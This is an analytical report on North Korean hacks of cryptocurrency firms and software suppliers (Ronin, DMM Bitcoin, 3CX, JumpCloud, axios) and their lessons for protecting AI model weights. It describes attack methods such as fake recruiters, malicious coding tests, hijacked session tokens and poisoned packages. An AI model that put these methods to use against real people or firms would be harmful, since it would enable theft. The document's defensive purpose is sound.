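# What state-sponsored attacks on cryptocurrency firms show about threats to AI model weights

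## The attackers, the targets and the terms used

Hackers working for the North Korean state have stolen about $12.8 billion in cryptocurrency since 2017, in roughly 100 thefts. These figures come from *North Korea Has Stolen USD 12.8 Billion in Crypto*, published on 30 October 2026 by TRM Labs, a specialist in tracing stolen cryptocurrency. Victims, police agencies and security firms have described many of the thefts in detail. Their accounts are also relevant to the security of frontier AI labs, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which train the most capable AI models.

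Cryptocurrency firms and AI labs are alike in how their engineers work. Both keep a digital asset of enormous value within reach of engineers who use ordinary laptops, install software that strangers wrote and answer messages from people they have never met. Fortune (2026), citing the FBI, traces the $1.46 billion theft from the Dubai exchange Bybit in February 2025 to the laptop of one software developer, who worked for an outside supplier. Binance, the world's largest exchange, lost more than $6.3 billion in October 2026. *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that Binance first blamed an engineer's laptop and then said it had found "additional points of breach".

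### How each kind of firm holds its asset

Cryptocurrency exists as entries on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. The owner moves funds by signing a transfer with a private key, a secret number short enough to copy onto a slip of paper. The computers check only that the signature is valid, so a thief who has the key can move the funds just as the owner can, and no bank can reverse the transfer. Stablecoins, tokens pegged to an ordinary currency, are a partial exception because their issuers can freeze them.

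An exchange must pay out withdrawals at all hours, so it keeps part of its funds in hot wallets, which are stores of cryptocurrency connected to the internet. It usually keeps the keys to the rest offline. Staff could not approve every withdrawal by hand, so an internal system called a signing service receives requests and authorises transfers with the firm's private keys. For large reserves, many firms prefer a multisignature wallet, which releases funds only when a set number of people or keys approve, such as three out of five.

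A thief can therefore either copy the keys or leave them where they are and get the firm's own people or systems to sign the wrong transfer. The ledger looks much the same either way. *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026), by Chainalysis, another tracing company, reports that the attacker in the Binance theft submitted valid signed authorisations to one hot wallet, while other wallets appeared to send their funds through ordinary signed transfers.

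Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Whoever copies them can run the model without its developer. RAND, a US research organisation, explained in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) why they are the natural target for theft. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, whereas running a finished model cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, the word fragments that such models read and write. To run stolen weights, a thief would need only computing power and the model's architecture, the structure fixed before training begins, which the thief might be able to infer from the weights.

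While a lab trains a model, the weights are spread across the memory of thousands of chips, and the training software periodically saves complete copies, called checkpoints, to storage. The lab later loads the finished weights onto the servers that answer customers' requests, and researchers load further copies to test or refine them. Because a commercial model has to be available online, a lab cannot keep it offline as an exchange does its reserves. But the lab has two advantages over the exchange. First, most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the weights freely, so the lab can restrict access to a narrow interface. Second, the weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, while a private key is a few dozen characters. This size makes it worthwhile to set an upload limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time (also called an egress limit in the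 security literature).

Employees at both kinds of firm reach sensitive systems through accounts. When someone signs in, the computer stores a session token, which keeps the user logged in. A thief who has the token may not need the password or the second factor. Attackers usually gain such access through social engineering, which means deceiving people who have access to a system, or supply-chain compromise, which means reaching a target through software or services it gets from someone else. The standard precaution against a single employee being deceived is two-party authorisation, which requires a second person to approve a sensitive action. The multisignature wallet applies the same idea to money.

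### The North Korean groups

Newspapers tend to attribute all of these thefts to the "Lazarus Group", a name that *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025) describes as widely and often imprecisely used. The report comes from the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, through which eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, monitor sanctions on North Korea. According to the team, the Reconnaissance General Bureau, North Korea's main foreign intelligence agency, commands the country's most capable hackers. The bureau's 110 Research Institute contains at least four groups. Two of them, TraderTraitor and CryptoCore, date back to 2016 and 2017, when the bureau formed a team to steal cryptocurrency after other units had robbed banks. Analysts long treated the two as one group, called APT38 or Bluenoroff.

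Each security company also has its own naming scheme. American and Japanese agencies quoted in The Hacker News (2024) treat TraderTraitor, Jade Sleet, UNC4899 and Slow Pisces as the same group. The security company CrowdStrike gives North Korean groups names ending in "Chollima". Its *LABYRINTH CHOLLIMA Evolves into Three Adversaries* (2026) splits one long-standing group into three after a review of the company's historical data. The table matches names across the schemes. The matches with CrowdStrike's names are approximate and are based on malware and incidents that both CrowdStrike and the other source mention.

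| Group | Other names | Known for |
|---|---|---|
| TraderTraitor | Jade Sleet, UNC4899, Slow Pisces; CrowdStrike's Pressure Chollima | The largest cryptocurrency thefts |
| CryptoCore | Sapphire Sleet, Alluring Pisces | Cryptocurrency theft |
| Citrine Sleet | AppleJeus, Gleaming Pisces; probably CrowdStrike's Golden Chollima | Fake cryptocurrency trading applications; smaller, steadier thefts |
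| Temp.Hermit | Overlaps with CrowdStrike's Labyrinth Chollima | The Sony Pictures hack (2014), the Bangladesh central bank theft (2016), the WannaCry ransomware (2017) |

TraderTraitor matters most here. The FBI has used the name publicly since at least April 2022, when *TraderTraitor* (2022), by the FBI, CISA and Treasury, warned blockchain companies about it. Strictly, the FBI applies the name to a pattern of activity, and nobody outside the intelligence services can say how many people are behind it or whether they are always the same people.

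The thefts are meant to raise money for the state. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team concludes that the proceeds pay for procurement and for the nuclear and ballistic missile programmes, and CrowdStrike expects the thefts to intensify because the government also wants destroyers, nuclear-powered submarines and reconnaissance satellites. One participating government believes that Kim Jong Un probably has a direct line to the bureau for significant operations, down to individual hacking units if need be. Other North Korean units steal designs from defence and aerospace companies, and CrowdStrike finds that the thieves and the spies share tools and infrastructure. A state that already runs both kinds of operation would not have to build a new service to target an AI lab.

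### How much they have taken

Chainalysis estimated that North Korea stole $1.7 billion in cryptocurrency in 2022, and OCCRP's *$3.8 Billion in Crypto Stolen Last Year, Mostly by North Korea* repeats that figure. For 2024, the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team gives a total of at least $1.19 billion, counting only thefts that its members could attribute with a high degree of certainty. Chainalysis's 2024 total is higher, at about $1.34 billion. This is calculated from its statement, carried by Asia Times, that the 2025 total was at least $2.02 billion, $681 million more than the year before.

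The official figures for 2025 are consistent with that. According to Global Sanctions' *US Department of State statement on DPRK sanctions monitoring report* (2026), the monitoring team had counted at least $1.65 billion by September, and in January 2026 the US State Department added $400 million for the following three months, bringing the year's total to more than $2 billion. CrowdStrike's later figures, as Fortune reports them, are the same $2.02 billion and 51% rise that Chainalysis gave, so they probably come from Chainalysis and not from an independent count.

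The total jumped in 2026. TRM Labs counts $7.4 billion up to 30 October, of which about $6.36 billion came from Binance. Without that theft, the year's total would be roughly $1 billion, below 2024 and 2025. Five thefts (Binance, Bybit, Ronin, Bitget and DMM Bitcoin) make up $9.1 billion of the $12.8 billion that TRM Labs attributes to North Korea since 2017. Because a few large thefts dominate the yearly totals, they indicate little about how often the hackers try or how often they fail.

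North Korea's share of all stolen cryptocurrency has risen more steadily. TRM Labs' estimates, as reported by crypto.news (2026), were 22% in 2022, 37% in 2023, 39% in 2024 and 64% in 2025, and TRM Labs puts the share at 85% for the first ten months of 2026. Chainalysis estimates nearly 89% for about the same period, according to the Taiwanese outlet 品傳媒's *北韓駭客占今年加密駭案損失近89%* (2026), and reports that the average loss per attack rose from $50.65 million in 2021 to $185.65 million in 2026.

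The two companies' estimates differ more over longer periods. Chainalysis attributes $13.24 billion to suspected North Korean attacks since 2021, more than TRM Labs's total since 2017. Different rules for what counts as "suspected" could explain the difference. The Chainalysis figure almost certainly includes Binance, although the press reports do not say so, because otherwise Chainalysis's total would be about twice that of TRM Labs.

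On 12 November, the FBI blamed North Korea for a separate theft of $400 million by social engineering, according to SecurityWeek's *FBI Says US Seized $1.2 Billion Worth of Cryptocurrency Stolen From Binance* (2026). Bitget had already reported losing more than $387 million to North Korean hackers, so this may be the same theft.

### How investigators assign a theft to North Korea

Public attribution usually starts with the FBI. Its notice *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) came out five days after the theft and named TraderTraitor. The FBI took two days to attribute the Binance theft. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* quotes that statement, which is just as unqualified. Such notices give a conclusion and a list of wallet addresses for other firms to block, but not the evidence, which may include intelligence that the government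 will not publish. Outsiders therefore have to take them largely on trust.

Tracing the money is easier for outsiders to check, because anyone can read the ledger. Chainalysis blamed TraderTraitor for the Binance theft about eight hours after the first funds left, based on the blockchain activity it saw in that time. Its best evidence was that the thieves had mixed the proceeds with money from the Bitget theft, which investigators had already attributed to North Korea. It also cited the thousands of automated transactions and funds that kept returning to previously used addresses.

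This kind of evidence may identify the launderers rather than the thieves. Michael Barnhart, a researcher at the security company DTEX, told Greig that TraderTraitor hands stolen funds almost at once to Chinese money launderers, who take on the risk of losing them. If he is right, people who think they are watching North Koreans move the money are watching these contractors. The thief can then only be inferred from a familiar laundering pattern, and two groups that hired the same contractor could look alike. Shared wallets are better evidence than shared habits, but they also show only who handled the money, not who broke in.

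Malware is the third source. Programmers reuse their own code, and CrowdStrike's analysts trace the North Korean tools through several generations to a common source library active from 2009 to 2015. Such links are good evidence of the country behind an attack but weaker evidence of the unit, since the groups lend each other tools. Two of the three groups CrowdStrike identifies have reportedly used the same program to hide inside Windows. Intruders can also remove the evidence. Binance's chief executive said the attacker's tools destroyed themselves and their traces as the attack went on.

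North Korea denies involvement, as crypto.news reported after TRM Labs published its figures in spring 2026. The denial carries little weight for the largest thefts, because government agencies and private companies working from different material have named the same country. The specific group responsible is often less certain. CrowdStrike has high confidence that its three groups are distinct units, but it reached that view only after overturning its own earlier classification. TRM Labs attributed the April 2026 theft from Drift Protocol to a North Korean subgroup that it was still investigating. It is reasonable to treat North Korea's responsibility for the main cases as settled, and attribution to TraderTraitor as the best current judgement.

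### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Applying lessons from these thefts to AI labs requires a common measure of how strong an attacker is and how strong an attack a defence can withstand. *Securing AI Model Weights* provides the most suitable one. It draws on interviews with 32 people, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security. It defines five classes of attacker by the people, time and money behind an operation. It also lists 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories, which range from stolen credentials and unauthorised code to bribery and armed break-ins. The researchers asked the experts to score from 1 to 5 how feasible each vector was for each class.

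The five security levels are based on the five attacker classes. If an attack is feasible for a class, meaning it scores above 1, the measures against it belong in the corresponding level and every level above. The result was adjusted after further rounds of consultation.

| Security level | Attackers it should withstand | Rough size of such an operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
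| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attackers | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

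The classes describe operations rather than the countries behind them. RAND cites an allegation that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking, and the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team rates its programme as approaching those of China and Russia, so North Korea can presumably mount operations of the SL4 kind. But a theft that begins with a fake job offer to one engineer may be within the budget of the third class. The strength of the defence needed in each case therefore depends on what the attackers did, not on who they were.

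The levels are based on expert opinion. The experts gave similar answers about ordinary digital attacks, such as running unauthorised code or stealing credentials, but their answers varied widely on supply-chain attacks and on bribing, blackmailing or planting employees. The public record contains much more about the use of these latter methods against cryptocurrency firms than against AI companies, where it is thin. The researchers also warned that their scores may underestimate the most capable states, because publicly known attacks are only a fraction of the total.

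RAND's scale has changed little since. A June 2024 revision corrected the formatting and added to the appendix on attack vectors, but did not change the classes or levels. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* later applied the same five classes of attacker to the know-how behind the models. Neither document grades any named lab.

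## Fake recruiters at Ronin Network (2022) and DMM Bitcoin (2024)

Two of the five thefts that make up most of TRM Labs' total, Ronin in March 2022 and DMM Bitcoin in May 2024, apparently began when a supposed recruiter contacted an employee about a job. In both cases the transfers that emptied the wallets looked properly authorised. The evidence for the recruiter is much stronger in the DMM Bitcoin case, because American and Japanese investigators described the approach in an official statement. The account of the Ronin job offer comes from two anonymous people who spoke to a news site.

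### Ronin: five signatures out of nine

Ronin is a blockchain that the game developer Sky Mavis built for *Axie Infinity*, a game whose players could earn cryptocurrency. In November 2021 the game had 2.7 million daily users and $214 million a week in trading of in-game items, according to The Block's *How a fake job offer took down the world’s most popular crypto game* (July 2022). Players moved money in and out through a bridge, which held all their deposits together on Ethereum, a much larger blockchain, while they used matching tokens on Ronin. The bridge released deposits only when five of Ronin's nine validators, the computers that confirm its transactions, signed the withdrawal. Sky Mavis ran four of the nine. It had set the threshold at five because some validators kept falling behind the rest of the chain, and a stricter rule would presumably have delayed withdrawals.

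The weakness that the thieves later used dates from that same November. The network was so busy that Sky Mavis asked the Axie DAO, a community organisation that supports the game and ran another validator, to help distribute free transactions. The DAO let Sky Mavis sign various transactions on its behalf by adding the company to an allowlist. The arrangement ended in December 2021, but nobody took Sky Mavis off the list. The company disclosed this after the theft and again in Ronin's April 2022 post-mortem, *Back to Building*.

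Early in 2022, people claiming to represent another company approached Sky Mavis staff and encouraged them to apply for jobs, two people with direct knowledge of the matter told The Block. One said the approaches came through LinkedIn, and one described several rounds of interviews. A senior engineer went through the process and received a very generous offer in a PDF file. The company did not exist, and the file carried spyware that let the hackers into Sky Mavis's systems.

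Sky Mavis has confirmed only the outline of this. In its post-mortem, the company wrote that its staff faced constant spear-phishing (deceptive messages written for a particular recipient) on "various social channels" and that the attackers had compromised one employee, who had since left. It did not mention a recruiter, an interview or a PDF, and it declined to comment when The Block asked how the hack had happened. The two accounts are compatible, and the anonymous one is plausible because North Korean hackers were using the same approach elsewhere. On the day The Block's article appeared, the security company ESET published an investigation showing that Lazarus had posed as recruiters on LinkedIn and WhatsApp to target aerospace and defence contractors. ESET did not connect that campaign with Sky Mavis, but its findings show that North Korean hackers also used fake recruiters against companies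 whose valuable property was information rather than cryptocurrency.

The thieves worked their way from the employee's account through Sky Mavis's network to its four validators. They still needed one more signature, which they got through a Sky Mavis server that handled the fee-free transactions, because the Axie DAO's validator still accepted requests under the old permission. Sky Mavis says that five private keys were stolen, but also that the thieves obtained the last signature from the DAO's validator. If that second description is exact, they may have copied only four keys and had the fifth validator sign for them.

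On 23 March 2022, the attackers withdrew 173,600 ether, Ethereum's currency, and 25.5 million USDC, a dollar stablecoin, in two transactions. Fortune (2022) valued the loss at about $622 million on the day it became public, while The Block later gave $540 million. These figures imply roughly $3,440 and $2,960 per ether, so the two outlets probably used prices from different days.

Nobody at Sky Mavis noticed the theft for six days. The withdrawals carried valid signatures, so the bridge processed them like any others, and the company had no proper system for tracking large outflows. It found out on 29 March, when a user complained of being unable to withdraw 5,000 ether, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022), published that day. An alarm would have given exchanges and investigators almost an extra week to respond, though it would not have reversed the two transactions. Most of the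 money was still in the thieves' wallet when the company announced the theft.

The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group on 14 April, and the US Treasury sanctioned the address that had received the funds. Sky Mavis reported both actions in its running notice. They show who the US government holds responsible, but the account of the break-in still comes from Sky Mavis and The Block's two sources.

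Sky Mavis said the root cause was the small number of validators. It immediately raised the threshold to eight of nine, replaced its own validators, and planned to have 21 validators within three months and eventually more than 100. A threshold of eight would have stopped this theft, since the thieves had only five signatures. But the number of validators matters less than the number of separate organisations an intruder has to break into. Sky Mavis ran four validators and could still get a signature from a fifth, so breaking into one company was enough to get the five signatures required. A hundred validators would have the same weakness if one company ran most of them.

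Other changes dealt more directly with what had gone wrong. Sky Mavis said the rebuilt bridge would not release sums of this size without human involvement, and it gave its staff more training and work-only devices. The bridge reopened at the end of June. The company repaid users from its own funds and a $150 million investment round led by Binance.

### DMM Bitcoin: a deceived employee at the supplier

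DMM Bitcoin was a Japanese exchange that opened in January 2018. Ginco, a Japanese maker of wallet software for businesses, handled the exchange's deposits and withdrawals, according to Japanese police cited by The Japan Times. The recruiter approached someone at Ginco, and no published account suggests the thieves deceived anyone at the exchange in the same way.

Most of what the public knows about the DMM Bitcoin theft comes from a joint statement of 24 December 2024 by the FBI, the US Defense Department's Cyber Crime Center and Japan's National Police Agency. In late March 2024, a North Korean hacker posing as a recruiter on LinkedIn contacted a Ginco employee who had access to Ginco's wallet management system. The hacker sent a link to what looked like a pre-employment test, according to the statement as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *FBI Says North Korea Actors Stole $308 Million From Crypto's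 DMM* (2024). The test was a short malicious program on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The employee copied the program.

Tochigi Prefectural Police's *SNSでも情報漏えい対策* (2025), a leaflet on preventing leaks through social media, describes the case without naming either company and reports that the hackers got the employee to download the malware onto a work computer. If so, the malware reached that computer through a private job application.

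In mid-May, about seven weeks after the first message, the thieves used information from the employee's session cookies, a common form of session token, to pose as that person. This got them into Ginco's unencrypted internal communications system.

Late that month, a DMM Bitcoin employee made a genuine request to transfer funds. The agencies concluded that the thieves "likely used this access to manipulate a legitimate transaction request", as quoted by The Hacker News, and the exchange lost 4,502.9 bitcoin, worth $308 million. The agencies stated the recruiter's approach and the impersonation as fact, and inferred only how the thieves turned their access into a transfer. They did not explain which part of the request the thieves changed, or why neither company caught the change before the money left.

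DMM Bitcoin detected the loss at about 13:26 on Friday 31 May, according to AFP's *Japan crypto exchange says lost $300 mn bitcoin in 'leak'*. Japan's financial regulator ordered the exchange that day to report on the causes, the finance minister said in the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by SUZUKI Shunichi, Minister of Finance* (2024). The agency's *FSA Weekly Review No.605* (2024) dates the theft to 13 May, which would mean that the exchange overlooked it for 18 days. This is probably a slip for 31 May, because the minister said that the regulator acted on the day of the incident and Chainalysis referred at the time to "today's hack". If so, DMM Bitcoin noticed its theft within hours, compared with six days for Sky Mavis, but still could not recover the money.

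The exchange shut down after the theft. It had borrowed 55 billion yen, about $367 million, to replace the stolen bitcoin. In September 2024 a regional office of the finance ministry ordered it to improve its operations, after an on-site inspection found "material issues" in how it managed risks to its information systems and the risk of losing customers' cryptocurrency. In late November it agreed to transfer all its accounts and assets to a competitor, SBI VC Trade, by March 2025. The Record noted that when the exchange announced its closure, it had never fully explained the theft in public.

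Blockchain tracing could not fill that gap. Shortly before the joint statement, Chainalysis attributed the theft to North Korea and described an attack on "vulnerabilities in infrastructure". That fits the official account, but the ledger could not have revealed that a recruiter had written to an engineer at another company. The police found this out by investigating the intrusion itself. Jiji Press' *N. Korean Hacker Group Stole Assets from DMM Bitcoin* describes the announcement as part of a policy of "public attribution", which aims to deter attacks by naming those responsible.

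### Why a job offer works

Someone considering a new job has good reason not to tell colleagues, who might otherwise spot the deception. The requests are also normal, since companies send offers as documents and ask programmers to complete coding tests. At Sky Mavis, if The Block's sources are right, the engineer had sat through several interviews before the infected file arrived. Attackers have kept using the method. Binance's own investigation of the October 2026 theft described sham job interviews.

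Japanese officials published examples of such approaches on the same day as the joint statement. The Financial Services Agency's *Alert* summarises them briefly in English, and the full Japanese version, issued with the police and the national cybersecurity centre, gives more detail. The hackers use real people's names and photographs, often pose as executives, and tailor their first message to the skills listed on the target's profile. They might ask a programmer for lessons, or for help with a program that will not run. They may then suggest moving to another messaging service, possibly because it lets them delete what they have sent. Once they have stolen an employee's session, they quickly learn how the company's systems fit together and look for a way to use that employee's permissions to take funds. The officials drew these examples from their investigation but did not say which applied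 to Ginco.

Some of their advice depends on the employee seeing through the deception. They recommend asking a new contact for a video call and treating repeated refusals as suspicious. This test has become weaker. *暗号資産関連業者におけるサイバーセキュリティの課題と対策に関する研究調査* (2026), Deloitte Tohmatsu's study for the Japanese regulator, notes that state-backed attackers have used AI-generated video to deceive people in the cryptocurrency industry. The advice not to run a stranger's code on a work computer should remain useful for longer, because it limits the damage even when the employee believes the recruiter.

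### Why the approval rules failed

At Ronin, the thieves obtained enough valid signatures by breaking into one company. At DMM Bitcoin, according to the agencies, they altered an employee's genuine transfer request as it passed through the supplier, so checking whether a transfer was due at that moment would not have exposed the theft. To catch the change, someone would have had to compare the transaction awaiting signature with the employee's original request, using a channel the thieves did not control.

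An exchange has limited power to impose such checks on a supplier. Deloitte Tohmatsu notes that exchanges directly control only their own infrastructure and staff, and can influence outside services only through contracts and some monitoring. It describes outside services involved in handling keys or signing transfers as potentially fatal weak points, because a break-in there can lead directly to a loss of funds. These suppliers often have subcontractors, whom the exchange may be unable to trace.

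The figures in the same study support this concern, though less firmly than they first appear to. Using data from the security company SlowMist for January 2023 to January 2026, the consultants count only 17 thefts through compromised third parties, but these caused the largest losses of any method, at $1.59 billion. Bybit accounts for $1.46 billion of that. DMM Bitcoin must be in another category, because it lost $308 million and the second-largest case listed in this one is SwissBorg, at $42 million. Moving DMM Bitcoin to the third-party category, where the joint statement suggests it belongs, would raise the total to about $1.9 billion. Even with DMM Bitcoin included, the category would total only about $440 million without Bybit and drop to fifth place. Thefts through suppliers are rare, and the losses depend heavily on whether the supplier serves a very large exchange.

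Old permissions are easier to deal with. The Japanese alert recommends giving people only the access they need for a task and removing it promptly when the task ends. If the Axie DAO had followed this advice in December 2021, the thieves would have been one signature short in March 2022. It probably would not have protected Ginco, whose employee likely still needed the access that the thieves took over.

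The alert recommends detecting stolen sessions by looking for activity that does not fit the real employee, such as access at unusual hours, from a computer the company did not issue, or while the employee's own machine was switched off. For example, an employee in a distant time zone who normally connects during the Japanese night might suddenly start connecting by day as well. These checks can help because a thief who copies a session token does not automatically copy the employee's habits. No public account shows whether Ginco made such checks or whether they would have exposed the thieves in the roughly two weeks between the impersonation and the theft.

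Japan's exchanges have since had to examine their suppliers more closely. Their industry body, the JVCEA, ordered two rounds of checks at all members holding customers' cryptocurrency, one in September 2024 and another after the December statement. In its notice on preventing a repeat, *流出事故の発生を受けた再発防止の取り組みについて* (2025), the JVCEA proposed changes to its rules on outside contractors, wallets and withdrawals, to be followed by training and internal audits.

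## Compromised software suppliers: 3CX and JumpCloud (2023) and axios (2026)

Ginco was an obvious target for hackers who wanted to rob DMM Bitcoin, because it moved the exchange's money. North Korean hackers have also attacked suppliers whose products have nothing to do with cryptocurrency. In 2023 they broke into 3CX, which makes office telephone software, and JumpCloud, which manages employees' logins. In 2026 they took over axios, a free code library that web programmers worldwide build into their applications. A huge number of organisations use such products, but only a few hold anything these hackers want. The hackers picked out a handful of 3CX and JumpCloud customers to attack, whereas with axios they infected anyone who installed the malicious update. OpenAI was among those that received it.

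### 3CX: one tainted program leads to another

More than 600,000 organisations used 3CX's software for calls, video meetings and live chat, according to Zero Day's *Updates and Timeline for 3CX and X_Trader Hacks*. SecurityWeek reported that customers' security products began to flag the desktop application in late March 2023. Hackers had broken into 3CX and added malware to the application before the company sent it to customers.

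Mandiant, the Google-owned company that investigated, traced the break-in to X_TRADER, a financial trading program from Trading Technologies that a 3CX employee had installed on a personal computer in 2022. According to 3CX's *Mandiant identifies the source of internal network compromise*, the employee's copy came from Trading Technologies' own website and carried a valid digital signature in the company's name, so a user who checked both would have found nothing wrong. Trading Technologies had reportedly retired the program in 2020, but people could still download it in 2022.

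The malware inside X_TRADER gave the hackers full control of the personal computer, and Mandiant believes they took the employee's 3CX login from it. Two days after infecting that computer, they used the login to enter 3CX's network through the connection staff used for remote work. They collected more passwords as they moved through the network and eventually reached the machines on which 3CX builds its Windows and Mac applications. 3CX then distributed the tampered applications to its customers through its own distribution system.

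Mandiant had never before seen one software supply-chain attack lead to another, according to Computer Weekly's *3CX incident may be world's first double supply chain attack*. Trading Technologies objected to the description. Zero Day's *Software Maker 3CX Was Compromised in First-of-its-Kind Threaded Supply-Chain Hack* reports that its spokesperson said it had never supplied 3CX and had no relationship with the company. That objection is fair, but the lack of a business relationship makes the case more worrying. 3CX could have audited all its suppliers and still missed the risk, because the connection between the two firms was an employee's private interest in trading.

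Trading Technologies counted only 97 people who downloaded the tainted version of X_TRADER, though it stayed online for nearly a year. The security company Symantec reported in April 2023 that, besides 3CX, the program had let the hackers into two energy organisations, one in the United States and one in Europe, and two organisations involved in financial trading. Hackers who poison a trading program presumably hope to infect traders, so they may have reached 3CX by luck, then recognised the opportunity and used it.

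It is uncertain how long the hackers were inside 3CX. Early estimates put the break-in around autumn 2022, but SecurityWeek pointed out that Google's researchers had seen Trading Technologies' website serving malware in February 2022. If the employee installed X_TRADER then, the hackers had more than a year before anyone noticed. Google published its finding in March 2022, a year before the 3CX compromise came to light. Mandiant did not tell Trading Technologies that X_TRADER had carried malware until 11 April 2023.

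The hackers reached many organisations but went further with very few of them. The tainted 3CX application could deliver a program that stole information. *Cryptocurrency companies targeted via Gopuram malware through the 3CX attack* (2023), by the Russian security company Kaspersky, describes a second, more capable program, a backdoor that lets an intruder come back and control the machine. Kaspersky saw infected 3CX installations all over the world, with the most in Brazil, Germany, Italy and France, but found the backdoor on fewer than ten machines. It observed that the attackers had a specific interest in cryptocurrency companies.

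Kaspersky mainly sees computers that run its own products, so the true number is probably higher. Even a number many times higher would be a tiny fraction of 3CX's 12 million users. The hackers most likely used the data the first program collected to choose who received the second, though Kaspersky's figures don't show how they chose.

MITRE ATT&CK's *3CX Supply Chain Attack*, an entry in a public catalogue of hacking campaigns, lists both defence and cryptocurrency among the sectors the hackers went on to target. When Mandiant published its findings in April 2023, its head of cyber-espionage analysis said the company had not yet seen the hackers make money directly from the intrusions. The public evidence therefore covers how the hackers got in much better than what they gained.

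Mandiant had high confidence that the group behind the 3CX attack, which it calls UNC4736, was connected to North Korea. MITRE associates UNC4736 with AppleJeus. Kaspersky also linked the attack to North Korea, because it had found the same backdoor three years earlier at a cryptocurrency company in Southeast Asia, on machines that also held AppleJeus malware. The AppleJeus links point to Citrine Sleet, the group known for fake trading applications, rather than to TraderTraitor.

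### JumpCloud: an early alarm that came too late for some customers

Three months later, TraderTraitor compromised JumpCloud, a Colorado company. JumpCloud runs an online service that more than 200,000 organisations use to manage their employees' logins and computers. An administrator can use the service to send instructions to staff machines remotely, for example to install a program, and so can a hacker who controls it.

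JumpCloud's fullest account of the attack is *June 20 Incident Details and Remediation*, by its chief information security officer (Phan, 2023). On 20 June 2023 the hackers tricked a software engineer into downloading malicious code onto a JumpCloud-issued computer, which gave them a developer's access. Two days later they moved to other systems and scheduled programs to run there at a later date.

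JumpCloud's security tools raised an alert early on 23 June. The company cut off the engineer's account and replaced the passwords and keys that it knew the hackers had touched. It did this less than three days after the first deception, but the scheduled programs were still in place. When one of them started on 27 June, JumpCloud noticed it the same day, called in outside investigators and the police, and began rebuilding its systems. It found no sign at that point that customers had been harmed.

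On 5 July, a day after rebuilding the last system known to be affected, JumpCloud found false entries in its database. The hackers had inserted them on 27 June to make particular customers' computers download malware. They targeted fewer than ten devices at fewer than five organisations, or at most about one in 50,000 JumpCloud customers.

The September account corrects the dates given in July. *Incident Details* (Phan, 2023) had dated the deception to 22 June and the discovery to 27 June. The September account's dates are more reliable because they rest on a completed investigation. They also show that JumpCloud had a warning four days before the hackers reached its customers, which the July notice did not mention.

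JumpCloud did not name those customers. Mandiant investigated the intrusion at one of them, a US software company, according to TechTarget's *Mandiant: JumpCloud breach led to supply chain attack*. It examined four infected Macs there, which Cybersecurity Dive calculated to be at least 40% of the devices hit. Mandiant attributed the attack to UNC4899, its name for TraderTraitor, and concluded that the hackers wanted to get from JumpCloud into companies connected with cryptocurrency, CyberScoop reported. The hackers also accidentally revealed an internet address in Pyongyang, so the attribution is strong. The motive is less certain, because Mandiant inferred it from the group's habits and the victims it knew about, and JumpCloud did not mention cryptocurrency or financial losses in its notices.

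Phan blamed part of the damage on keys and passwords that never expired and that developers could access in their work. JumpCloud began replacing them with temporary ones. It also required several people to approve any access to data that could affect customers' devices, and was working to tie such access to a request from the customer. That last measure addresses the same gap as at DMM Bitcoin, where nobody checked that what the system was about to do matched the customer's request.

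### axios: three hours on the public registry

3CX and JumpCloud are companies with staff and security budgets, but much of the software inside modern applications comes from volunteers. Programmers download it as packages from public registries. Each package can require others, called dependencies, which install automatically with it. axios, a package that helps JavaScript programs exchange data with websites, is one of the most popular on npm, the main JavaScript registry. According to Google, the two axios release lines usually get over 100 million and 83 million downloads a week.

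The hackers needed only one person's account, the lead maintainer's. *Re: Axios Supply-Chain Attack* (Solar Designer, 2026) quotes at length from the maintainer's post-mortem, which describes how they got it. About two weeks before the attack, someone posing as the founder of a real company invited the maintainer to a workspace on Slack, the office messaging service. The workspace carried the company's branding and had channels, posts and what seemed to be profiles of its team. During a later video meeting, apparently with several people present, a message appeared saying that something on the maintainer's computer was out of date. The maintainer installed the missing item, thinking it belonged to the meeting software, and this gave the hackers control of the computer and the npm account.

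At 00:21 UTC on 31 March 2026, the hackers published a version of axios that brought in a malicious dependency. They published a second, from the older release line, at around 01:00, and the first outside detections came at about the same time. Users posted warnings on the project's page, but the hackers used the maintainer's account to delete them. Datadog Security Labs' *Axios npm supply chain compromise* explains that another member of the project saw what was happening but lacked the rights to stop it. This person drew attention to the deleted warnings and contacted npm, which removed both versions at 03:15.

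According to the maintainers' times, the first version was available for two hours and 54 minutes. Google's analysis, *North Korea-Nexus Threat Actor Compromises Widely Used Axios NPM Package* (Larsen, Lenz and colleagues, 2026), gives the end of the window as 03:20, a difference of five minutes, so the window was about three hours on either account. Some organisations may have stayed exposed for longer, because companies keep local copies of packages to speed up installation. Google advised them to clear those copies so that later installations would not bring the malware back.

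The number of infected computers is much harder to establish. At an average rate, 100 million downloads a week would mean about 1.8 million in three hours. But projects set to use a specific older version of axios would have kept downloading that version, so presumably far fewer than 1.8 million downloads contained the malware. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera, 2026), a later Google review, describes the scope as broad but gives no count. It says that Google helped affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries, and that the malicious update had reportedly spread to several of the tens of thousands of packages that depend on axios. Datadog, which sells monitoring software and published one of the analyses, found that the attack had affected several of its own components.

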